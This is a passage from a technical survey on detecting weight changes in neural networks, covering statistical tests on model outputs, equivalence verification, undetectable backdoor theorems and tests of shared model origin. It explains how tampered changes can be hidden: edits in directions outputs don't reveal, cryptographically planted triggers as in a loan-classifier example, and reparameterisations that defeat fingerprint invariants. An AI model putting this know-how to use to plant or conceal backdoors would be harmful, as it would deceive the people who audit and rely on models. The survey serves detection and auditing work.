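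Chauvin and colleagues call $h^\top J^\top F^{-1} J h$ the squared signal-to-noise ratio, $\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)$. They proved that if the false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, the best possible test misses the change with a probability that approaches

$$\Pr\!\left[Z \le Q_\alpha - \epsilon\sqrt{n}\;\mathrm{SNR}(h)\right]$$

as $n$ grows and $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and $Q_\alpha$ is the value it exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For 5% false alarms and 5% misses, $Q_\alpha$ is 1.645, and $\epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{SNR}(h)$ has to be twice that, 3.29. Squaring gives the number of samples:

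$$n \approx \frac{10.8}{\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)}.$$

Halving the size of a change therefore quadruples the number of queries needed. The formula also underestimates the number needed in practice, because it assumes the best possible test, which requires knowing both probability distributions in advance. A real tester has to estimate the original distribution from samples and usually doesn't know which tokens will become more likely.

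The tester can't control $h$, which depends on how someone changed the model, but can influence $J$ and $F$ through the choice of prompt. $F^{-1}$ gives more weight to probability shifts in tokens whose appearance varies little from sample to sample. For example, a 0.01 rise in a token's probability takes roughly a twenty-fifth as many samples to detect when the probability starts at 0.01 as when it starts at 0.5, because the starting variance is about 0.01 rather than 0.25.

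The same expression links the number of queries to the KL divergence. For small changes, the divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)$, so the tester needs about $5.4/D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples. A divergence of 0.01 takes about 540. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, describe the version averaged over many inputs,

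$$D \approx \tfrac12\,(\theta'-\theta)^\top G\,(\theta'-\theta),$$

where $G$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average of $J^\top F^{-1}J$ over the inputs. Many methods for limiting how much a network forgets during further training rely on this formula. Dhawan and colleagues show in several examples that it can work poorly even when computed exactly. It treats the output as a linear function of the weights, whereas the weights in different layers multiply one another. For large changes, it is safer to run both models and compare their outputs.

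### Changes that a prompt cannot reveal

If $Jh = 0$, the change has no first-order effect on the probabilities for that prompt, and the theory predicts that the test will flag it no more often than it flags an unchanged model. Continuous symmetries such as rescaling produce directions that satisfy $Jh = 0$ for every prompt. Other directions satisfy it only for particular prompts. For example, if a ReLU unit is off throughout a prompt, small changes to its outgoing weights don't affect the outputs for that prompt.

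With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $J$ has 49,999 rows, so in a model with a billion weights, at least 999,950,001 independent directions satisfy $Jh = 0$ for any one prompt. An accidental change is still very unlikely to lie entirely in the space they span, just as a random arrow in a room is unlikely to be exactly parallel to the floor. But someone who wants to hide a change can choose a direction in that space. Sending more prompts helps detect the change, because it stays invisible to first order only if $Jh = 0$ for every prompt.

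### Low temperature and tied tokens

The temperature affects both the signal and the noise. Chauvin and colleagues rewrite the signal-to-noise ratio in terms of the logits:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{T^2}\,h^\top J_z^\top\,\Sigma\,J_z h,$$

where $J_z$ is the Jacobian of the logits and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix for the full list of tokens at temperature $T$. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and the change shifts the gap between their logits by $\delta$, this becomes

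$$\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,\delta^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{10.8\,T^2}{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}.$$

Take a shift of $\delta = 0.01$. If the two logits are tied, then $p = 0.5$ and $p(1-p) = 0.25$ at any temperature. At temperature 1,

$$n \approx \frac{10.8 \times 1}{0.25 \times 0.0001} \approx 430{,}000.$$

Softmax divides the logits by the temperature, so at temperature 0.1 the same logit shift moves $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.525, instead of 0.5025 at temperature 1. This reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of a hundred, to 4,300.

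Now suppose the first token leads by 2. At temperature 0.1, softmax sees a gap of $2/0.1 = 20$, and $p(1-p)$ is about $e^{-20} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-9}$. The number of samples is

$$n \approx \frac{10.8 \times 0.01}{2.1\times10^{-9} \times 0.0001} \approx 5 \times 10^{11}.$$

| Temperature | Gap between the logits | $p(1-p)$ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (tied) | 0.25 | 430,000 |
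| 0.1 | 0 (tied) | 0.25 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 2 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $5 \times 10^{11}$ |

At the lower temperature, the second token appears about twice in a billion answers, which is so rare that a slight change in its frequency is almost impossible to measure. For a gap of 2, no temperature brings the number much below a million.

The theorem of Chauvin and colleagues describes the signal-to-noise ratio as the temperature approaches zero. The ratio falls to zero if a single token has the highest logit. If two or more tokens share the highest logit, the ratio grows without bound for almost every direction $h$. The exceptions keep the leading tokens tied to first order.

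Chauvin and colleagues observed many exact ties between tokens' logits, which would almost never occur if logits were exact real numbers. They attribute the ties to rounding and to variation between runs on the same service, which also make greedy decoding unreliable. They call prompts with tied tokens "border inputs" and built a method that uses them to monitor commercial models. A tester with grey-box access needs these prompts less, because they can see a shift directly in the output probabilities instead of estimating it from thousands of samples.

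### Measurements during training

Theory leaves open how closely the two kinds of distance track each other in real networks. In an early study, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, saved copies of a small image classifier throughout its training. They compared the L2 distance between the copies' weights with the root-mean-square difference between their outputs,

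$$\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert f(x_i) - f'(x_i)\rVert^2}.$$

A few hundred images were generally enough to estimate the second quantity to within a few percent.

Early in training, a given movement of the weights changed the outputs more than it did later. The ratio of output change to weight change settled at about the time the test error stopped falling, even though both the weights and the outputs kept moving. For most of training, larger weight changes between one pass through the training data and the next tended to go with smaller output changes. The distances of the weights and outputs from their starting points rose together, but the relationship between them changed during training. The same weight distance can therefore correspond to different amounts of output change, even within a single training run.

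Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, partly trained an image classifier, copied it, and finished training the two copies on the same data in different orders. When they copied a ResNet-20 network only 3% of the way through training, the distance between the finished copies' weights was more than half the distance a network's weights move over all of training. Yet every network on the straight line between the two sets of weights reached full accuracy.

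Two networks can be equally accurate and still give different answers, so the number of test images on which the two copies disagreed is more informative here than their accuracy. Copying later brought the finished weights closer together, but for most of the range it hardly changed the number of disagreements. Heavily pruned versions behaved differently. In a pruned ResNet-20, copying later reduced the weight distance, and disagreements fell from about 1,100 to about 350 of the 10,000 test images. Part of that fall came from better accuracy, which leaves less room to disagree, but disagreements also fell from 50% to 21% of the maximum possible. Weight distance was therefore informative about disagreements in the pruned networks but nearly useless in the unpruned ones trained on the same images.

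### Measurements on language models

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with published copies from many stages of training. They estimated the KL divergence between copies from the probabilities that each gave to 10,000 texts. Late in training, both measures grew roughly as powers of the number of steps $t$ since a starting copy:

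$$\lVert\theta_t - \theta_0\rVert^2 \propto t^{\,c_w}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \propto t^{\,c_q}.$$

Across five model sizes, $c_w$ was between 0.83 and 1.1, about what a random walk would give, and $c_q$ was between 0.15 and 0.33. Taking ten times as many steps multiplied the squared weight distance by 7 to 13, but the divergence by only 1.4 to 2.1. Most of the late drift in the weights had little effect on the outputs. Kishino and colleagues suggest this is because many different weight settings give the same function, but they call their analysis of the causes preliminary.

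They also measured typical divergences for several kinds of difference between models, in bits per byte of text:

| Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Copies 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| A model before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 (median) |
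| A model before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 (median) |
| Two models of the same type, picked at random | 0.95 (median) |
| Two models of any type, picked at random | 2.2 (median) |

Models trained from different seeds start from unrelated weights, yet their outputs were closer than those of a typical model and its quantized copy. This comparison is rough because the seed results come from one small Pythia model and the quantization results come from 50 popular models. The 8-bit and 4-bit results are easier to compare because they come from the same models. A 4-bit format rounds much more coarsely, since it can represent only 16 values while an 8-bit format can represent 256, but the median divergence rose only from 0.44 at 8 bits to 0.49 at 4 bits.

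An auditor may care more about whether a model has become worse at something than about how much its outputs have changed. *RL's Razor* (2025) tested how well various measures predict forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. The sum of absolute weight changes had a predictive score of 0.34. The L2 distance weighted by the Fisher matrix scored 0.58, as did the spectral norm of the weight change, which is the most that the change matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. Forgetting sometimes occurred even when the weights had moved little. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting much better, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

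That result came mostly from synthetic tasks, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship in its experiments on language models. The correlation between KL divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for only about 27% of the variation in that drop. Output distance seems to predict lost skills better than weight distance does, but it is far from a reliable measure of harm.

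### When a few weights matter more than the rest

Some language models depend on a handful of weights, which researchers call super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set between one and six of these weights to zero in each of five models. Earlier researchers had located the weights by looking for unusually large hidden activations. The paper reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Setting two of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights to zero raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In Mistral-7B, setting a single weight to zero made perplexity infinite and cut accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the same as guessing.

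In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues deleted two of the largest weights instead, and performance hardly changed. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so this deletion probably moved the weights further than the one that ruined OLMo-1B. The five models may have super weights elsewhere, since size alone evidently doesn't identify them. Any threshold on L2 distance loose enough to allow ordinary fine-tuning would almost certainly miss both deletions.

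Position also mattered when weights were retrained instead of deleted. Training 4,096 weights at super-weight positions in OLMo-1B, with everything else frozen, reduced its accuracy on the science questions from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised it to 64.2%. This comparison used only one random seed.

Almost any prompt would reveal a ruined model, but a small change in weights can also do damage that shows up on only some inputs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, worked with image collections such as PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They searched within a fixed L2 distance of a trained classifier's weights for weights that would widen the performance gap between one kind of image and another.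 For one classifier trained on PACS, they found nearby weights that reduced accuracy on one kind of image by more than 30% and left it roughly unchanged on another, so a tester who had only the second kind would have seen almost no damage.

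## Changes that no practical test can find

A tester who compares outputs can notice a change only by sending an input that it affects. Suppose two models give different answers to a fraction $q$ of all inputs, and the tester sends both models $n$ inputs, each drawn independently at random. Each input misses the difference with probability $1-q$, so all $n$ miss it with probability

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}.$$

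For a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference, this probability has to fall to 0.05, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

If the models differ on one input in a million, the tester needs about 3 million queries to have a 95% chance of finding a difference. A tester who finds no difference in 10,000 queries can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the models differ on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000.

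Hidden triggers can be far rarer than that. If a trigger requires 128 bits of the input to have particular values, a random input contains it with probability $2^{-128}$. The formula then gives about $10^{39}$ queries, which would take about $3 \times 10^{22}$ years at a billion queries a second.

The value of $q$ also depends on where the inputs come from, and an attacker can choose a trigger that is rare in the data the tester is likely to use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but these checks miss what it does on rare inputs. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested,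 that guarantees approval.

### Proving that two networks agree

A test covers only the inputs that the tester tries, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out. Two definitions of agreement are common. Networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ are ε-equivalent on a region $X$ if their outputs are always closer than some tolerance $\varepsilon$:

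$$\lVert f_1(x) - f_2(x) \rVert < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

They are top-1 equivalent on $X$ if they always give the same top answer:

$$\arg\max_i f_{1,i}(x) = \arg\max_i f_{2,i}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

Two networks with nearly the same outputs can still give different top answers when two answers are nearly tied. Doubling all of a network's outputs, on the other hand, leaves every top answer the same.

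*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning et al., 2021) showed that proving ε-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) showed the same for top-1 equivalence. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running both networks on it. Deciding whether any counterexample exists is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which makes it coNP-complete.

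The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which can be on or off. Within any one on-off pattern, both networks are linear and easy to compare, but 200 units can have up to $2^{200}$ patterns. The fast algorithm of Gegenfurtner and colleagues is consistent with these results because it tests for exact equality and handles only a restricted class of networks.

Verifiers are designed to avoid checking the patterns one by one. They compute a set that contains every output a network can produce for the inputs in a region, but may also include outputs the network never produces. If this set is too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the region and repeats the computation on each part.

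Bounding the two networks separately works badly. If a verifier knows only that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1, even when the networks are identical. VeryDiff, the verifier that Teuber and colleagues built for their 2024 paper, therefore also bounds the difference itself, one layer at a time. If $h$ and $h'$ are the values that enter a layer in the two networks, then

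$$(Wh + b) - (W'h' + b') = W(h - h') + (W - W')h' + (b - b').$$

For two copies of the same network, every term on the right is zero at every layer, so the proof is immediate. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example where bounds computed separately for each copy accumulate errors, while the bound on the difference stays at exactly zero.

The formula also shows that small weight differences make the proof easier. In the 2021 experiments, an earlier verifier called ReluDiff quickly handled rounded copies, whose weights differed from the originals' by 0.00009 on average. It was much slower on retrained copies, whose weights differed by 0.48 on average, and it failed to finish within three hours for the tighter tolerances. Reordering the hidden units would cause the same problem, so the tester would have to align the networks first.

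### What current verifiers can handle

The largest networks in the VeryDiff experiments had three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Their total of 3,072 hidden units equals the number in just one of the twelve feed-forward layers of the smallest GPT-2. These networks classify handwritten digits, and the verifier checked them only on inputs in small regions around particular images. In some of these regions every pixel could vary slightly, and in others 15 to 24 chosen pixels could vary freely.

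Even then, VeryDiff often ran out of time. One set of 701 questions was about a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units and a copy without 5% of those units. VeryDiff settled 414 of them within the two minutes allowed for each, proving ε-equivalence in 352 cases and finding a counterexample in 62. It settled 794 of 3,200 questions about classifiers that the team had pruned and retrained, including the largest classifiers.

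For wide ranges of inputs, the team used networks with only 20 to 80 units per layer. Pruning a network almost always changes some of its answers, so the team asked for a weaker guarantee, that the two networks give the same top answer wherever the reference model's confidence is at least a threshold $\delta$. Of 1,600 such checks on networks that classify particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, 1,427 had a counterexample, and VeryDiff proved agreement in 77. One proof, for a network with two hidden layers of 20 units and a threshold of 0.9, took about 300 seconds.

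These proofs assume exact arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues note that no available equivalence verifier comes with a sound argument that its results still hold under the rounding errors of real computers. Tools that analyse the program itself, including its rounding, have an upper limit of 64 to 512 units per network, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

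Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a single network always treats similar inputs similarly, which also requires comparing two computations, in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. They tested their verifier on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) deals with large models, but it checks whether two programs carry out the same model's calculation, not whether two different sets of weights give the same function.

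A less demanding approach is to accept a probabilistic guarantee. According to *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), *SimCert* (2026) provides such guarantees for quantized and pruned networks. They may be good enough for checking that compression has done little damage, but they are a poor defence against sabotage, because two networks that agree on 99.9999% of inputs can still differ on those that contain a trigger.

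### Triggers that no efficient test can find

All of these proofs need a reference model. The bank in the loan example has none, because it receives only the classifier that may contain a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues asked what a dishonest trainer could hide from such a customer.

They compare two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier $h$. The dishonest one produces a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can slightly alter an input so that $\tilde h$ changes its answer. The trigger is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which procedure a classifier came from. More exactly, for every efficient test $A$ that returns 1 as an alarm, the gap

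$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\Big|$$

has to be negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than one over any power of that parameter. The test's power is then practically equal to its false-alarm rate.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, whatever the training procedure, a dishonest trainer can plant a trigger that is undetectable to testers with black-box access. They assume only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

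The theorem guarantees more than the definition requires. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the tampered classifier and the original differ, even if they can query both classifiers and read the tampered one's weights. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones either. Having a reference model therefore doesn't help output tests detect this kind of trigger.

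Faster equivalence verifiers wouldn't solve this problem either. Suppose a verifier could always decide quickly whether two networks agree on a region of inputs. A tester could then split the inputs in half, keep a half on which the networks disagree, and repeat until one input was left. This would find a triggered input without the key, which the theorem rules out if one-way functions exist.

Reading the weights may still expose the tampering, because the altered network contains an extra component that checks for the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise this component, but they show that it can be small and need not add layers to a network that already has at least four.

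They also proved two theorems about testers who can read all the weights and have the training data. Both concern networks with a single hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the incoming weights at random and trains only the outgoing weights. One covers hidden units that compute a cosine. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as does much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The other covers ReLU units and assumes that it is hard to find a faint, sparse pattern in random data. In both cases the trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

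These white-box results are further from practice than the black-box one. Developers normally train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues present their constructions as a proof of concept. With the cosine network, anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can work out the key by subtracting one from the other. A later analysis found a more basic weakness in that construction, which is that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work at least as well as the planted one, so the key gives its owner no advantage.

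Other researchers have extended the theory to more realistic models. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues obtained white-box results for a class of neural networks and language models, using a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique is still far too slow for practical use, and even the honestly trained models must contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary models lack. In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues gave a result for pre-trained image classifiers, again under an assumption about finding sparse patterns.

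### Triggers that no test at all can reliably find

All the theorems so far limit the tester's computing time. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that limit for a particular class of deep networks. They use the total variation distance between two probability distributions,

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, \tilde p) = \frac12 \int |p(\theta) - \tilde p(\theta)|\, d\theta,$$

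where $p$ describes the weights that honest training produces and $\tilde p$ those that dishonest training produces. This distance is the largest possible gap between a test's power and its false-alarm rate. If it is 0.05, a test with 1% false alarms catches at most 6% of tampered models, however long it runs.

The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, which training never changes. It takes $n$ inputs and gives $m$ outputs, with $m$ much smaller than $n$.
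- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than fixed factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

For every efficient training procedure that produces such networks, there is a dishonest version for which

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right).$$

The tilde means that the formula omits logarithmic factors. A cryptographic assumption is needed only to show that the key gives its owner an advantage that nobody else can efficiently obtain, not to prove the bound.

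Here, unlike in the loan example, the key lets its owner change any input into a clearly different one that gives almost the same output. In a system that compares faces or looks for banned images, this could produce false matches or hide real ones. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use. The trainer could reveal the key to prove who made the model, and anyone could check the proof with two queries.

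The bound is nearly the best possible for this construction, because a simple test comes close to it. In an honest first layer, the squares of the weights add up to $mn$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2mn}$. Planting the key lowers the average by up to $m$, which is a shift of

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2mn}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{2n}}$$

standard deviations. A tester can therefore add up the squares and raise an alarm if the total is low.

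Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on a network for clothing images with $n = 784$ and $m = 256$. The formula gives a shift of up to 0.40 standard deviations. If honest and tampered networks were equally common, a tester who looked only at this total would guess right about 58% of the time at best, compared with 50% by chance. The theorem's bound is weak at this size, since $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57 even before the omitted factors. Reducing $\sqrt{m/n}$ to 0.01 would require 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate the actual total variation distance for their network.

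The conditions exclude most networks in use. Ordinary ReLU units violate the second condition because they turn every negative number into zero, so the experiment used a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead. The later layers also can't reduce the number of values, so the network produced a long list of features for each image instead of choosing among ten kinds of clothing. A separate linear classifier could identify the clothing from these features with about 89% accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover language models because training changes all their layers, including the first.

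### Why it matters who made the change

All these theorems compare a tampered model with the range of models that honest training could have produced. None of them makes a tampered model indistinguishable from a particular honest model whose weights the tester already has. If someone edits a model after its release, anyone with an authenticated copy of the original can detect the change by comparing hashes, or subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly where they differ, even if cryptography hides what the edit does.

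Comparing weights doesn't expose a dishonest trainer, because the tampered model is the original and its hash and signature are valid. It can also fail to expose someone who tampers with a hosted service, because customers can't read the weights the service runs. Even customers who have the authentic public version on their own machines may be unable to find any input on which it differs from the hosted one.

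An announced modification is harder to judge. If a company fine-tunes a public model and releases the result, comparing the two files confirms that the weights have changed but doesn't show whether the change includes a trigger. The tester then has to search the new weights for one, much as if there were no original. This can still work against less careful attackers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that triggers planted by corrupting the training data generally don't meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods can detect the traces.

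Customers who can't trust the trainer could ask for proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. Cryptographic methods can provide this, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because the white-box attacks tamper only with those. The customer could supply them, the trainer could prove that they were properly drawn, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. None of this helps much if the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise and so can't specify the procedure in advance.

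A defender can also try to disable a trigger without finding it. One way is to train the network further, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change it. Another way is to add random noise to each input and average the network's outputs. They proved that this works if the trigger's alteration to the input is much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that needs a larger alteration, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

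## Experiments on detecting shared origin from weights

Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so a simple distance between weights often reveals a copy that nobody has tried to disguise. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.99 between Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and six fine-tuned versions of it. Six unrelated models scored between 0.01 and 0.27. But reordering the hidden units in Llama-2-7B's feed-forward layers reduced the similarity between the original and reordered layers to about zero.

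Besides using alignment or invariants, testers can deal with this by shuffling the units at random to see what distances arise by chance.

### Aligning the units

In a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, each hidden unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight. The units of the earlier example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, are $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$. In the swapped copy they appear in the opposite order. To align the two networks, the tester multiplies each unit of the original by each unit of the copy, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

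| | Copy's first unit (−1, 2) | Copy's second unit (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original's first unit (3, 1) | −1 | 10 |
| Original's second unit (−1, 2) | 5 | −1 |

Pairing the units in order gives a total of −2, and pairing them crosswise gives 15. The squared distance between the networks is the sum of their squared norms minus twice this total, so the crosswise pairing reduces it from 34 to $15 + 15 - 30 = 0$.

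Choosing one entry from each row and each column to get the largest total is a linear assignment problem. A layer of 3,072 units has far too many orderings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm, which dates from 1955, finds the best one in time that grows roughly as the cube of the number of units. Matching units this way doesn't undo rescaling. If someone has rescaled the first unit by 10, the best pairing still leaves a distance of 27, so the tester first has to put all units on a common scale, for instance by rescaling each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm.

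Deeper networks are harder. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, looked for the reorderings $P_1, \dots, P_{L-1}$ of network $B$ that maximize

$$\langle W_1^A, P_1W_1^B\rangle + \langle W_2^A, P_2W_2^BP_1^\top\rangle + \cdots + \langle W_L^A, W_L^BP_{L-1}^\top\rangle,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. $P_1$ reorders the rows of the first matrix and also the columns of the second, so the best order for one layer depends on the orders of its neighbours.

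Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best combination of reorderings is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, the problem of placing factories on sites so that shipping between them costs as little as possible. If $C$ holds the amounts shipped and $D$ the distances, the task is to minimize $\langle PCP^\top, D\rangle$, with the same reordering $P$ for rows and columns. The network problem allows different reorderings, $P$ and $Q$. Adding a large number $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $C$ and subtracting it from the diagonal of $D$ produces a term $-\lambda^2\,\mathrm{tr}(PQ^\top)$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. This term makes every solution with $P \neq Q$ worse than every solution with $P = Q$. A fast method for aligning networks would therefore also solve the quadratic assignment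 problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

Ainsworth and colleagues settled for an approximate method. If all the reorderings except $P_\ell$ stay fixed, finding the best $P_\ell$ is an ordinary assignment problem. The algorithm visits the hidden layers in random order, solves this problem for each, and repeats until nothing changes. It always stops, because every change raises the total and there are only finitely many orderings, but it may not find the best one. It took 3 seconds on a network with three layers of 512 units and 33 seconds on ResNet-50, a common image classifier.

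The repeated passes made a large difference when Ainsworth and colleagues used the method to merge two ImageNet classifiers by averaging their aligned weights. The merged network was 51% accurate when they let the algorithm finish, and about 7% accurate when they stopped it after one pass.

Matching units between two networks is NP-hard in the worst case, but it is much easier when one is a disguised copy of the other, because each unit has one counterpart with nearly the same weights. In a few trials with randomly reordered copies, the algorithm recovered the exact reordering in three or four passes.

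In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth and colleagues aligned two wide image classifiers trained from different random weights, and could then average them with no loss of performance along the straight line between them. A good match after alignment therefore doesn't show that one network inherited weights from the other. A test for shared origin has to compare the distance between the two networks after alignment with the distances between unrelated networks after alignment.

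Searching over more kinds of transformation makes this problem worse. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, tried to undo a rotation of a model's weights by solving for the rotation that best aligned them with the reference model's weights. The same procedure also found a rotation that aligned models with no common origin.

### Products of neighbouring matrices

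A tester can avoid the search by computing an invariant, such as the product of a layer's two weight matrices. Reordering cancels out of it, because $W_2P^\top PW_1 = W_2W_1$, and so does rescaling. For the two-unit network the product is

$$1 \times 3 + 2 \times (-1) = 1.$$

Swapping the units only changes the order of the two terms, and rescaling the first unit by 10 gives $0.1 \times 30 + 2 \times (-1) = 1$.

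The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, whose two weights are both 1, also has a product of 1, but at $x = 2$ it returns 2 instead of 6. Equal products therefore don't show that two networks are the same, although different products do rule out one being a reordered or rescaled copy of the other. The path products of Gonon and colleagues would distinguish these two networks because they keep the contributions 3 and −2 separate, while the matrix product adds them.

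Multiplying a layer's weight matrices together also loses information in large networks. A feed-forward layer in the smallest GPT-2 has about 4.7 million weights in its two matrices, but their product has only about 590,000 entries. Two separately trained layers are still very unlikely to have the same product by chance. However, someone can secretly change a layer by adding to $W_1$ any matrix $M$ for which $W_2M = 0$, which leaves the product the same but generally changes the function. Comparing products can therefore help trace a model's origin, but it can't certify that nobody has tampered with the model.

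It is also easy to overlook a symmetry when designing an invariant. HuRef, a test that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, uses products such as

$$E\,W_QW_K^\top E^\top,$$

where $E$ is the embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector for each token. Including $E$ makes a reordering of the residual stream cancel too. But the product leaves out the learned scales of the normalization step between the embedding and the query and key matrices. Zhu and colleagues rotated Llama-2-7B's residual stream, chose new scales, and adjusted the next matrices to compensate. The model computed the same function as before, but the similarity between its HuRef invariants and the original's fell from 1 to between 0.08 and 0.10. Three unrelated models scored up to 0.13. Writing the scales into the product on both sides, as $E\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W_QW_K^\top\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)E^\top$, would make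 this particular disguise cancel, but other disguises might still work.

### A null distribution from shuffled units

Alignment and invariants both produce a number, which still needs a null distribution. Because unrelated models of the same design are scarce, Zhu and colleagues get the null distribution from the reference model itself, by treating reordered copies of it as substitutes for new training runs:

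1. Choose a measure of similarity, such as minus the L2 distance, and compute it for the reference model and the suspect.
2. Reorder the reference model's hidden units at random, compute the similarity between the reordered copy and the suspect, and repeat this $T$ times.
3. Count the reordered copies that are at least as similar to the suspect as the reference model is in its original order. The p-value is
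$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{T + 1}.$$

If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy, each of its units still resembles the unit with the same number in the model it was copied from. The original order therefore fits much better than any random one, and the count is zero. With 99 reorderings, this gives a p-value of 0.01, the smallest possible.

The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. Zhu and colleagues count models as independent in this sense even if they learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs. The p-value is exact under two assumptions about the reference model:

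- The procedure that drew its starting weights treats all hidden units alike, so every ordering of them was equally likely.
- Training treats them alike too. If $A$ stands for the whole training process, $\theta^0$ for the starting weights and $\pi$ for a reordering, then
$$\pi(A(\theta^0)) = A(\pi(\theta^0)).$$
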